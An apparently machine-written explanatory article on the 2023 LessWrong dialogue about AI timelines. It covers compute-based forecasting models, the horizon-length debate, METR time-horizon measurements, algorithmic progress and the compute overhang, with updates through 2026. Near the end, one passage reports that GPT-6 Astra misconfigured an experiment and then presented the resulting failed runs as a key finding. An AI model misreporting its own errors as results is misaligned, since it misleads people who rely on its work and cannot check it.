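# The 2023 LessWrong dialogue on AI timelines between Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil

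## The dialogue, its two questions and the three answers

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given milestone. It is usually a probability distribution over years, and people quote its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. In November 2023, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on such forecasts met to work out why their medians were decades apart. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT; Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving; and Ege Erdil at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

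Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, hosted the dialogue and published it there as *AI Timelines* (2023). The participants typed their messages, and the exchange lasted three hours. Habryka began by putting everyone's distributions side by side and asking each forecaster which of their own beliefs the other two would most dispute. Most of the first half was about the differences between Kokotajlo and Cotra, and most of the second was about Erdil's disagreement with both of them.

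### The questions and the medians

Habryka set two questions beforehand so that the participants would not talk past each other. The first, taken from one of Cotra's slide decks, was when AI would be able to take over 99% of the jobs that people in 2023 did entirely remotely. Remote work is a useful measure because it is all done on a computer, so the answer does not depend on progress in robotics.

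The words "able to" mean that the question asks when the jobs could be automated, and employers might take years after that to automate them. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, had made the same distinction. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts a task as one that AI could "readily" perform if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year of prioritising them, whether or not they do so. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI might go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, while actual deployment over a similar range would take about ten.

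Another problem with the 99% threshold is that a small share of jobs could delay the milestone. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in the discussion of his essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) whether people might reserve 1% of remote jobs for humans, for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. If they did, the milestone could come years later without any important change in AI.

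Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's 13 (2036) and Erdil's 40 (the early 2060s), though Erdil also spoke loosely of 2065.

The second question was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177. Kokotajlo later explained his date. He expected AI that matches humans across most cognitive work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) around 2027, AI far beyond any human within a year, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three years of that. He did not expect energy use to look at all unusual in 2027.

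### A forecast built on computing power

All three forecasters started from the same kind of three-step model, which treats AI timelines as a question about computing power.

The first is to estimate how much computing it would take to train the AI in question, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The best-known attempt is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI with as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined this more precisely as a tenfold speedup in economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half.

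Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such a system, so Cotra used quantities from biology as anchors for her estimate. One anchor starts from the computing that a human brain does, adjusted for how long the AI must work at a task before it learns how well it did. Another, far larger, is all the computing that animal brains did over the course of evolution. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. Holden Karnofsky, who explained the method to general readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, thought it was the best available but acknowledged that it had little history compared with something like climate modelling.

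The second step is to project when a developer could afford that much computing. Three things push the date closer: chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and researchers find methods that get the same result from fewer operations. Davidson multiplies the three together into a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = quality of the algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If 2025 methods need a tenth of the operations that 2020 methods needed, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP in 2020.

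A rough calculation shows how the models arrive at a date. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Davidson's median requirement for AGI, using 2020 algorithms, was 10^36, a gap of thirteen orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, a little over half an order of magnitude. At that rate, the gap would close in about 23 years, in 2043. The real models also account for factors such as the eventual slowdown in spending growth, since at some point the largest training run would need most of the chips in the world.

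Davidson's main addition was the third step, in which AI that falls well short of AGI can already do part of the work of AI research, which brings AGI closer. His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one that can do a fifth of them. In his simulation, crossing that gap took about 12 years with human researchers alone, and about 5 years when AI took over research tasks as it became able to do them.

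Davidson's full model gave a median of 2043 for AGI, compared with 2053 for Cotra's framework with the same training requirements. Help from AI accounts for only part of the ten-year difference, because he also allowed for larger budgets and for companies using enormous computing power to run their models. The limitations he listed include that the model leaves out data as an input and delays in deployment, and that it assumes some amount of computing would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020.

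Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050 when she finished her report and about 2040 by 2022. The biggest reason she gave in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was that she had come to think a less capable AI would be enough. It would need to automate only most of machine-learning research, since the resulting AI researchers could soon work out the rest. Both dates are for a different event from the one in the dialogue, so her 13-year answer there is not a further update to the same forecast.

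The model's weakest input was the pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other component, and she based her figure mainly on one study of image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, describes a later check by John Crox, who used Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Better algorithms had been multiplying effective compute about threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold. Total effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and with the corrected inputs Davidson's model gives 2030. The error was large but limited to one input, and it made the forecasts too late.

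### What each forecaster did with the model

All three knew this model well. Davidson thanks them for feedback on his report, and Kokotajlo wrote most of the explanation of the framework in the companion post. Erdil's employer, Epoch AI, had programmed the model, as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes, and Erdil was working on newer versions.

Kokotajlo called the model his starting point. In 2020 he had compared it with about half a dozen alternatives, including polls of AI scientists, extrapolation of world economic output and what stock prices might imply, and gave them only a little weight. He disagreed with Cotra about the first step, estimating the training requirement. His estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower than hers, partly because he had lost faith in the comparison with the human brain and partly because he thought AI could learn long tasks by practising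 mostly on short ones. At 3.6-fold growth a year, three orders of magnitude take five or six years, which would account for a good part of the nine-year gap between their medians. A lower requirement also puts the date within the period when companies can still scale up quickly just by spending more on existing chips.

Cotra had already moved towards Kokotajlo on both points. She now expected large language models plus a lot of tinkering to get there, though with bigger models and more tinkering than he expected, and thought the useful question was how many more GPT-like steps it would take. She put about 25% on a world at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median and about 15% on one at least as slow as Erdil's. Kokotajlo put about 50% on the fast world, and Cotra remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% is roughly one bit of evidence, equivalent to a single observation that one of them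 finds twice as telling as the other does. (In odds the gap is threefold, so slightly more than a bit.) Disagreements that small are hard to settle by argument, even when they produce medians that look far apart.

Erdil said that if he took Davidson's framework to be basically right, his distribution for remote jobs would more or less match Cotra's. But he gave only a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would judge the framework to have captured all or most of what mattered. In the other 50% of cases, he saw no clear path to AGI. Some route through better software might exist, but he found it much less compelling, so he fell back on the long timescales that suit a technology people believe is possible but have no concrete plan for building.

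An invented example shows how this produces a median of 40 years. Suppose that if the model is right, the chance of reaching the milestone by year 40 is 85%, and that if there is no known path, the chance is 15%. Give each case equal weight:

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%

The median is then year 40, although neither case alone has a median near it. If the weight on the model rises to 70%, the chance by year 40 becomes 64%, so the median moves earlier. In this toy version, most of the difference between Cotra and Erdil comes from a single judgement about how far to trust a model.

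The mixture also makes sense of Erdil's very long tail. He gave a one-third chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it would take more than 175. If nearly all of that probability comes from the half with no known path, then within that half the chance of it taking more than 75 years is about two-thirds, and the chance of it taking more than 175 is about two-fifths. Erdil did not offer this breakdown. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, and not 300 or 3, Erdil answered that he was giving the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition. But he found it hard to believe that 300 more years of progress in hardware and software would not be enough.

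His 50% is five times the 10% that Cotra set aside in 2020. Both are allowances for the model failing, but hers was for the anchors being too low, while his was for the whole framework leaving out something important.

### Extreme conclusions and the record of past forecasts

The 50% came from what Erdil called his "general skepticism of arguments that imply wild conclusions". He was thinking mainly of the energy question. He said one can tell a compelling story in which energy use rises a thousandfold within 10 or 20 years and another in which it does not, and he found it hard to judge how convincing either should be. The same skepticism also widened his forecast for remote jobs, but by less.

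Kokotajlo thought that discounting a conclusion because it sounds strange was a poor guide to the truth on such matters, and that it worked better to build models and have people with different views argue over them. Erdil replied with an analogy to fractional Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes only part of what their own model recommends, because the model has a good chance of being wrong and the market's odds may be more accurate. He did not claim that investors were betting against AGI, since he found it hard to say what market prices would look like if they expected it soon.

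Erdil's rule is reasonable, but it is hard to say where it should stop applying. A thousandfold rise in world energy use is about ten doublings. Kokotajlo's date leaves less than ten months for each, while the fastest doubling so far took about 18 years, from 1960 to 1978. Erdil's own date of 2177 would also break that record, though by much less, since it requires a doubling about every 15 years for a century and a half.

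Cotra defended the model on its track record. She said compute-based forecasting was pretty much the only approach that had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting, and she singled out the roboticist Hans Moravec. Erdil was unimpressed. He said he understood second-hand that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If it happened around 2037 instead, Moravec would have underestimated the wait by a factor of about two.

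Erdil seems to have had the wrong date. Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, gave 2010 as the year by which a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power, but it put human-level machines 40 years away, in 2028. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of how his forecasts changed, Moravec recalls putting the brain at 10 trillion operations a second and expecting a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. If human-level machines arrived in 2037, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 40, a respectable error for a forecast made in the 1980s. But one good forecast is weak evidence for a method, and Cotra was choosing it with hindsight.

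Cotra's second argument did not depend on Moravec. Before seeing any evidence, she said, one might have given even odds to two possibilities: AI gets steadily more interesting as computing power grows, or it stays dull however much power there is, because some deep insight is missing. She thought the years since should push anyone hard towards the first. Erdil agreed but said this did not settle the matter, because he would expect more computing power to make AI more interesting even in a world where scaling never reaches AGI.

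His remaining doubt was about his ability to notice what an argument leaves out. He gave the example of Cotra's evolution anchor, which he had once taken as a solid upper limit because evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computing, so that amount must be enough. Later he saw that the argument lacked a correction. Only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to do the calculation, so evolution may have been lucky on Earth and could typically need much more computing. When he worked through the details, the correction turned out to make no real difference, but he had missed it the first time.

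## Whether AI can learn long tasks from mostly short ones

Kokotajlo's and Cotra's estimates of the training requirement differed partly because they disagreed about how AI learns long tasks. The horizon length of a training task is how long it runs before the AI gets feedback. This is under a second for balancing a broom on one end, but it can be months or years for decisions about running a company. According to the horizon length hypothesis, AI needs far more computing to get good at tasks with long horizons.

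### The cost of long training tasks

In Cotra's original model, the training requirement was roughly a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per second to run the model × number of training examples × seconds per example

If an AI has to work for a day instead of a second before each piece of feedback, each example takes 86,400 times as much computation. In the dialogue, Kokotajlo recalled that the model's medium-horizon case assumed an average of 10,000 to a million seconds per example, or about three hours to twelve days. Cotra had put most of her probability on medium and long horizons.

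Kokotajlo expected that nearly all the training could be short, with a little long-horizon training as a "cherry on top". He imagined 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million tasks of a million seconds each, or perhaps fewer. If each short example counts as one second, the two parts come to the same amount:

short examples: 10^14 × 1 second = 10^14 seconds

long tasks: 10^8 × 10^6 seconds = 10^14 seconds

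So the long tasks only double the total. If all 100 trillion examples had to be a million seconds long, the total would be 10^20 seconds, a million times that of the short training alone. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson assumed, effective compute would double in about six months and grow a millionfold in about eleven years.

This shows that training on the mixture would take few resources, but not that it would work. With only one long task for every million short examples, the model would have to learn most of what it needs from the short ones. Kokotajlo allowed that getting it to work might take a few years of tinkering.

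By 2023 Cotra largely agreed with Kokotajlo. She had expected long-horizon training mainly because it might teach AI to learn very new things efficiently. That ability seemed less important to her if the AI only had to speed up machine-learning research, where it would not need to cope with slow feedback in unfamiliar settings.

### Learning on the spot and recovering from errors

Cotra's estimate stayed higher than Kokotajlo's partly because in-context learning was weak. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn something new from the material it is given, without retraining. Cotra was unimpressed by the in-context learning that people praised in GPT-3. A user would show GPT-3 a few English sentences with their French translations, and it would then translate another English sentence. But GPT-3 had already learned both languages in training, so it learned from the examples only that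 the task was translation.

GPT-4 was much better, and users could teach it new games, although it may have already seen those games in training. Cotra thought it was still well below human level at this, despite being very strong at skills like coding. She connected this weakness with tests by ARC Evals (later METR), in which AI agents got stuck on chores such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. She thought developers could work around it. Models already know a lot from training, and developers can have them write down lessons from experience and look them up later, though all of that takes extra work.

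Her other worry was robustness, or whether a system behaves reliably when given strange or deliberately misleading inputs. She compared the problem to self-driving cars. Five or ten years before the dialogue, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or adversarial situations. Handling those situations took considerably bigger vision systems and a lot more tinkering with the cars, which were only starting to be viable in 2023.

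Kokotajlo replied that AI can make errors as long as it notices and recovers from them often enough for a large group of agents, working in parallel, to keep making progress. He also thought robustness was improving. Cotra accepted the point about recovery, and said they were arguing about whether AI would take four years or longer to get there. She added that doubt about almost anything pushes such a short forecast later, because there is little room for the date to come sooner.

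There is now some evidence that recovering from mistakes matters as much as Kokotajlo said. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) found that AI could complete increasingly long software tasks, and attributed this largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But greater reliability is closer to what Cotra was asking for, and the result covers only software.

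### From the savannah to the boardroom

The dispute about transfer, which means applying what one has learned in one domain to a very different one, was harder to settle. Cotra borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, yet the same brains build rockets and run companies. Language models had generalised further than sceptics expected in 2020, but Cotra had not seen them transfer skills that broadly. She was unsure whether they would in the next several years, but leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

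Cotra thought AI could speed up research even if it was much narrower than a human engineer. If developers trained an AI on exactly the work they wanted done, it could have instincts for coding, much as evolution gave grizzly bears instincts for catching salmon. A baby from the Stone Age could learn to code if it grew up today, but she doubted that a coding AI with a body would quickly learn to catch antelope.

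Erdil expected that in ten years AI would still be really good at some things and strangely incompetent at others. He thought it might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code that runs badly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions are promising. As an example from 2023, he cited GPT-4's reported inability to play tic-tac-toe. Readers who tried it found that GPT-4 could follow the rules, but one spent about an hour trying and failing to get it to play optimally.

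Cotra and Erdil therefore held similar views on transfer. They differed over how much AI could do without it, and Cotra said the awkward gaps in a specialised AI's abilities were why she found Erdil's slow world plausible. This matters because they were forecasting when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. A superb coding AI with no other skills could not do most of those jobs, so on Cotra's route to 99%, it would have to help researchers build a broader AI.

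The participants found an observation that would change minds. In their example, developers train an AI to play unfamiliar video games, using only platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. They then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen, and it plays decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025 he would probably move substantially towards shorter timelines. By Habryka's summary, strong transfer of this kind would bring Erdil's timelines closer to Cotra's and Cotra's closer to Kokotajlo's. The question was a crux for both Erdil and Cotra, meaning that a change in their answer would change their conclusion. Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux for himself, since he expected specialised AI to be enough.

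The test depends heavily on what the AI was trained on. When Kokotajlo later proposed a scenario in which a model plays some video games decently on its first try, another participant pointed out that someone with Erdil's views should ask how similar those games were to the ones in training. A commercial model has probably been trained on a lot of text about first-person shooters, so its success at one would be weaker evidence than success in the imagined experiment.

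AI's abilities have grown unevenly. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) reported that AI could handle mathematical tasks about as long as the software tasks it could handle, but that the visual computer-use tasks it could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter. This fits Cotra's picture of specialised AI, though METR attributed the difference partly to poor perception, which is a narrower problem than an inability to learn.

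Cotra's own expectations were wrong in a similar way. She had thought a useful assistant for booking flights and restaurants would arrive before AI could do coding tasks of more than an hour. By early 2025, AI could do those coding tasks, but she still had no booking assistant she wanted to use.

### Time horizons are not horizon lengths

Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra started a funding programme for benchmarks that would test AI agents on realistic tasks, most of them taking an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to come close to the maximum score in two to three years. She guessed that by the end of 2024 agents would be reliable on moderately difficult half-hour tasks but would struggle with anything over an hour. In early 2025, she wrote in a review under the dialogue that agents were already doing self-contained programming tasks that would take experts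 several hours. AI looked likely to come close to the maximum score on the benchmarks in 1 to 1.5 years, about twice as fast as she had expected.

One reader objected that models still failed every attempt at almost all the CyBench hacking challenges that had taken people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that ordinary professionals would need much longer.

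METR bases a measure on such timings. It has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is four hours.

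Despite the similar name, a time horizon differs from horizon length. Horizon length is how long an AI waits for feedback on a training task. A time horizon describes what an AI can do after training, measured by how long the work takes a person. The AI usually finishes much sooner. A programming task that takes a person 27 hours also provides feedback throughout, because the AI can run its code and read the error messages at any point. A long time horizon therefore does not prove that AI can learn from slow feedback. It would be expected if Kokotajlo was right about training on short tasks, but the measurements do not show how much developers trained the AI on long ones.

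The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, estimates that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original trend, which doubled every six or seven months, pointed to one-month tasks in 2030. At the new rate, models would reach them in the second half of 2027. A month of work is 167 hours, or about 600,000 seconds, which is not far from the length of Kokotajlo's long tasks.

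ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but this bias could not be tested without more data from METR.

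Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not be an equally hard step for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier progress somewhat less impressive, but the growth since March 2025 has all been above 30 minutes.

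Cotra, who now works at METR, has found the pace hard to predict even a year ahead. In January 2026 her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her first forecast and far below her second, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

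In the same essay she gave a reason why long tasks might need little special training. A month-long project is much easier to divide than a one-hour debugging job, in which each step depends on the one before, and many of the longest software projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the pieces and others completing them. Cotra thought this probably would not fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But she thought it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. This is a stronger version of Kokotajlo's argument that long tasks are largely made of short ones.

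### Work that is hard to check

Most of this progress is on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train AI by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds. Such training is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. So something like the horizon length hypothesis may still hold, even though AI can now do long programming tasks.

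METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgement about research was one of the weaknesses Erdil had predicted.

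Epoch AI has tested AI on its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that AI could take over the task. The leading models averaged 65% in October and did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models for the November round and found that none met the standard on any task, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

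Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that AI could usually do acceptably at the first attempt, so AI's failure on all the remaining tasks is a little less damning than it sounds. But those tasks are ordinary parts of remote jobs, and an employee who handed in the same work would have to redo it.

AI companies' internal data may show an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the METR time horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes extrapolations from METR's work, not METR's direct measurements, so the comparison does not refute the measured trend. But it suggests that assuming AI can handle real jobs as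 long as its time horizon is risky.

In the comments under the dialogue, Kokotajlo described a practical test that he and Erdil had agreed on. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who does not write code, but he has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. The test was whether AI assistants could replace machine-learning engineers well enough for him to carry out most of these ideas. He would design the experiments and interpret the results, and the AI would write and debug the code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, by November 2027, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15. If it happened by Kokotajlo's date, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

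The test leaves most of the judgement to Kokotajlo and has the AI do what it does best, so progress since 2023 favours his side. But he would have to trust work he cannot check. When Hong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Kokotajlo had told Cotra in 2023 that AI would notice its errors and recover from them, but GPT-6 Astra did not notice this one.

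## Whether AI will speed up AI research before compute growth slows

Kokotajlo and Cotra both thought AI might have its most dramatic early effect on AI research itself. That would shorten timelines only if better engineering could substitute for more computing power. Habryka had doubts about this because his impression in 2023 was that there had been little algorithmic progress for several years, and that most of the gains had come from training existing designs with more computing power.

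Erdil's best guess was that better algorithms had kept doubling effective compute about once a year, and Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed. Erdil said this looked unimpressive only because companies were scaling up computing power so much faster. Kokotajlo also said that algorithms had supplied roughly half of all progress, which is not quite consistent with that rate. If computing power quadruples each year and better algorithms double its effectiveness, algorithms supply only a third of the progress in orders of magnitude.

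### How fast algorithms improve

Most later estimates are higher than Erdil's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The range is so wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret. A common method is to pick a level of ability and track how fast the least compute used to reach it falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method and finds annual reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. The method can also overstate progress when a company trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model needs much less compute, but only because someone has already trained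 the larger one.

It is also unclear how much of the progress came from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continues up to 10^23 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-3's training run, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold.

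That is a very long extrapolation from small experiments. But if it is even roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from many new inventions came from a couple of old ones, whose benefits increased as training runs grew. AI engineers could not speed up that part of the progress without more chips. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest, and AI might be able to improve data without a larger training run.

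### Engineers at ten times human speed

Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research in stages. In 2023, chatbots and coding assistants were helping engineers work slightly faster. Later, every researcher at an AI company would have a team of virtual engineers that worked at ten times human speed and sometimes made dumb mistakes. Eventually, people would watch while something like a million AI agents did the research 10 to 100 times faster than people could.

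Kokotajlo, who worked on improving models' capabilities at OpenAI, thought his team could go about ten times faster with AI systems as engineers. He meant that algorithms would improve ten times as fast, while the supply of chips grew as before.

Kokotajlo also thought these engineers were fairly close. He did not believe that ten years, or four orders of magnitude of training compute, separated GPT-4 from an AI that could do an OpenAI engineer's remote work at ten times the speed. Cotra thought four orders of magnitude sounded roughly right. Suppose she was right, and that algorithms double effective compute each year while training compute quadruples:

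normal progress: 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, so 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 years

algorithms improving ten times as fast: 3.0 + 0.6 = 3.6 orders of magnitude a year, so 4 ÷ 3.6 = 1.1 years

The 4.4 years is the wait for the engineers, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, so they would arrive in the second half of 2027. Once they were at work, closing another gap of the same size would take the 1.1 years.

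The growth rates in this example are probably too low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, and with Ho's tenfold algorithmic progress, the engineers should have arrived in mid-2025. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced only an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So either the gap was more than four orders of magnitude or algorithms have improved more slowly than Ho thinks.

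The example's biggest omission is researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If engineers wrote code ten times as fast, they would soon have to wait for chips to run it on.

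Kwa (2026) cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that allows for this:

speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, researchers who work ten times as fast speed up research by a factor of only 3.5. In the example above, the second gap would then take 2.4 years instead of 1.1. To speed up research tenfold, they would have to work about 66 times as fast.

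Cotra's objection was more practical. She suspected that each half-step between GPT generations had taken hard work on many fronts, such as processing long texts more efficiently, keeping large numbers of chips busy during training and turning the model into a usable product. She therefore did not expect a system that seemed to do an OpenAI engineer's job to bring a full tenfold speedup straight away. Companies would first have to fit it into their work and then reorganise the work around it, while the system helped to improve itself. She expected the tenfold speedup after that, and a hundredfold one later.

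Kokotajlo's argument also depended on his low estimate of what it would take to train AGI. He said that if he still thought AGI might need a model with 100 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), he would expect fast engineers to use up the easy improvements and then stall until bigger computers arrived.

### The compute overhang

In 2023, AI companies could still train much larger models just by spending more on existing chips. The participants called this room for growth a compute overhang. Once it ran out, companies would need more data centres, chip factories and factory equipment, which take years to build.

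Habryka asked how likely AGI was before compute growth slowed. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI could do 99% of remote jobs by then. Kokotajlo's estimate was about twice as high. The slowdown turns small disagreements about how much compute AGI needs into larger ones about when it will arrive. If progress slows from 0.9 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, each further order of magnitude takes two and a half years instead of about one.

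Training runs have not become nearly as expensive as Cotra expected. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. The largest known run by compute, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, Erdil expected runs of 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2027, slightly earlier than he expected.

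Companies' total budgets, however, have reached the size Cotra imagined for a single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If final training runs are still a small part of such budgets, companies could make them several times larger by moving money from other uses, but this would leave less for experiments and serving customers.

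There are signs, though, that compute growth is becoming harder to sustain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute has grown. To keep up that pace, training runs have to last longer or use a rising share of the chips. Epoch AI also expected that in the third quarter of 2026, the capital spending of five big technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, would overtake the cash from their operations.

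### From the laboratory to everyday use

Cotra was surprised by how few good products companies had built on language models. The products she had pictured for 2021 arrived in 2023. The participants called the tedious engineering that turns a capability into something that works "schlep", and Cotra thought AI would need a lot of it before it could speed up research.

Kokotajlo replied that the delay showed how long it takes to make a product for the public, and that the models were more capable than their products suggested. He said AI companies could use rough tools internally long before anyone else could. He added that by the time AI could work as a remote engineer, it could also do much of the schlep. He admitted he had overestimated how eagerly companies would take the fastest route to AGI. He now thought that schlep and a lack of conviction might hold them back more than limits on computing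 power over the next five years, but would delay AGI by only a few years.

Another participant compared AI's progress to revenue growth. Going from $1 billion a year to $100 billion is easier than going from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and doubling the speed of AI research seemed to them more like the second. Kokotajlo thought the difficulty depended on when one tried. He expected the first doubling to be easy because so many easy improvements were still available.

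In early 2025, Cotra wrote that AI agents had become useful to programmers but not to many other people. She said most people expect a technology to become a little useful to them, then very useful, long before it is powerful enough to kill them, so she understood why people without useful AI tools found warnings about superintelligence hard to believe. She counted the lack of working personal assistants as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo gave it little weight because he had expected such assistants only a year or two before superintelligence.

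Other workers have started to catch up. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users of the coding agent Codex who are not software developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The number grew only 12-fold among OpenAI's own non-developers, probably because many of them were already using Codex. That fits Kokotajlo's prediction that AI companies would be the first to benefit.

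### How much faster the work has become

OpenAI reports that until June 2026, its research agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each one worked by a human. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

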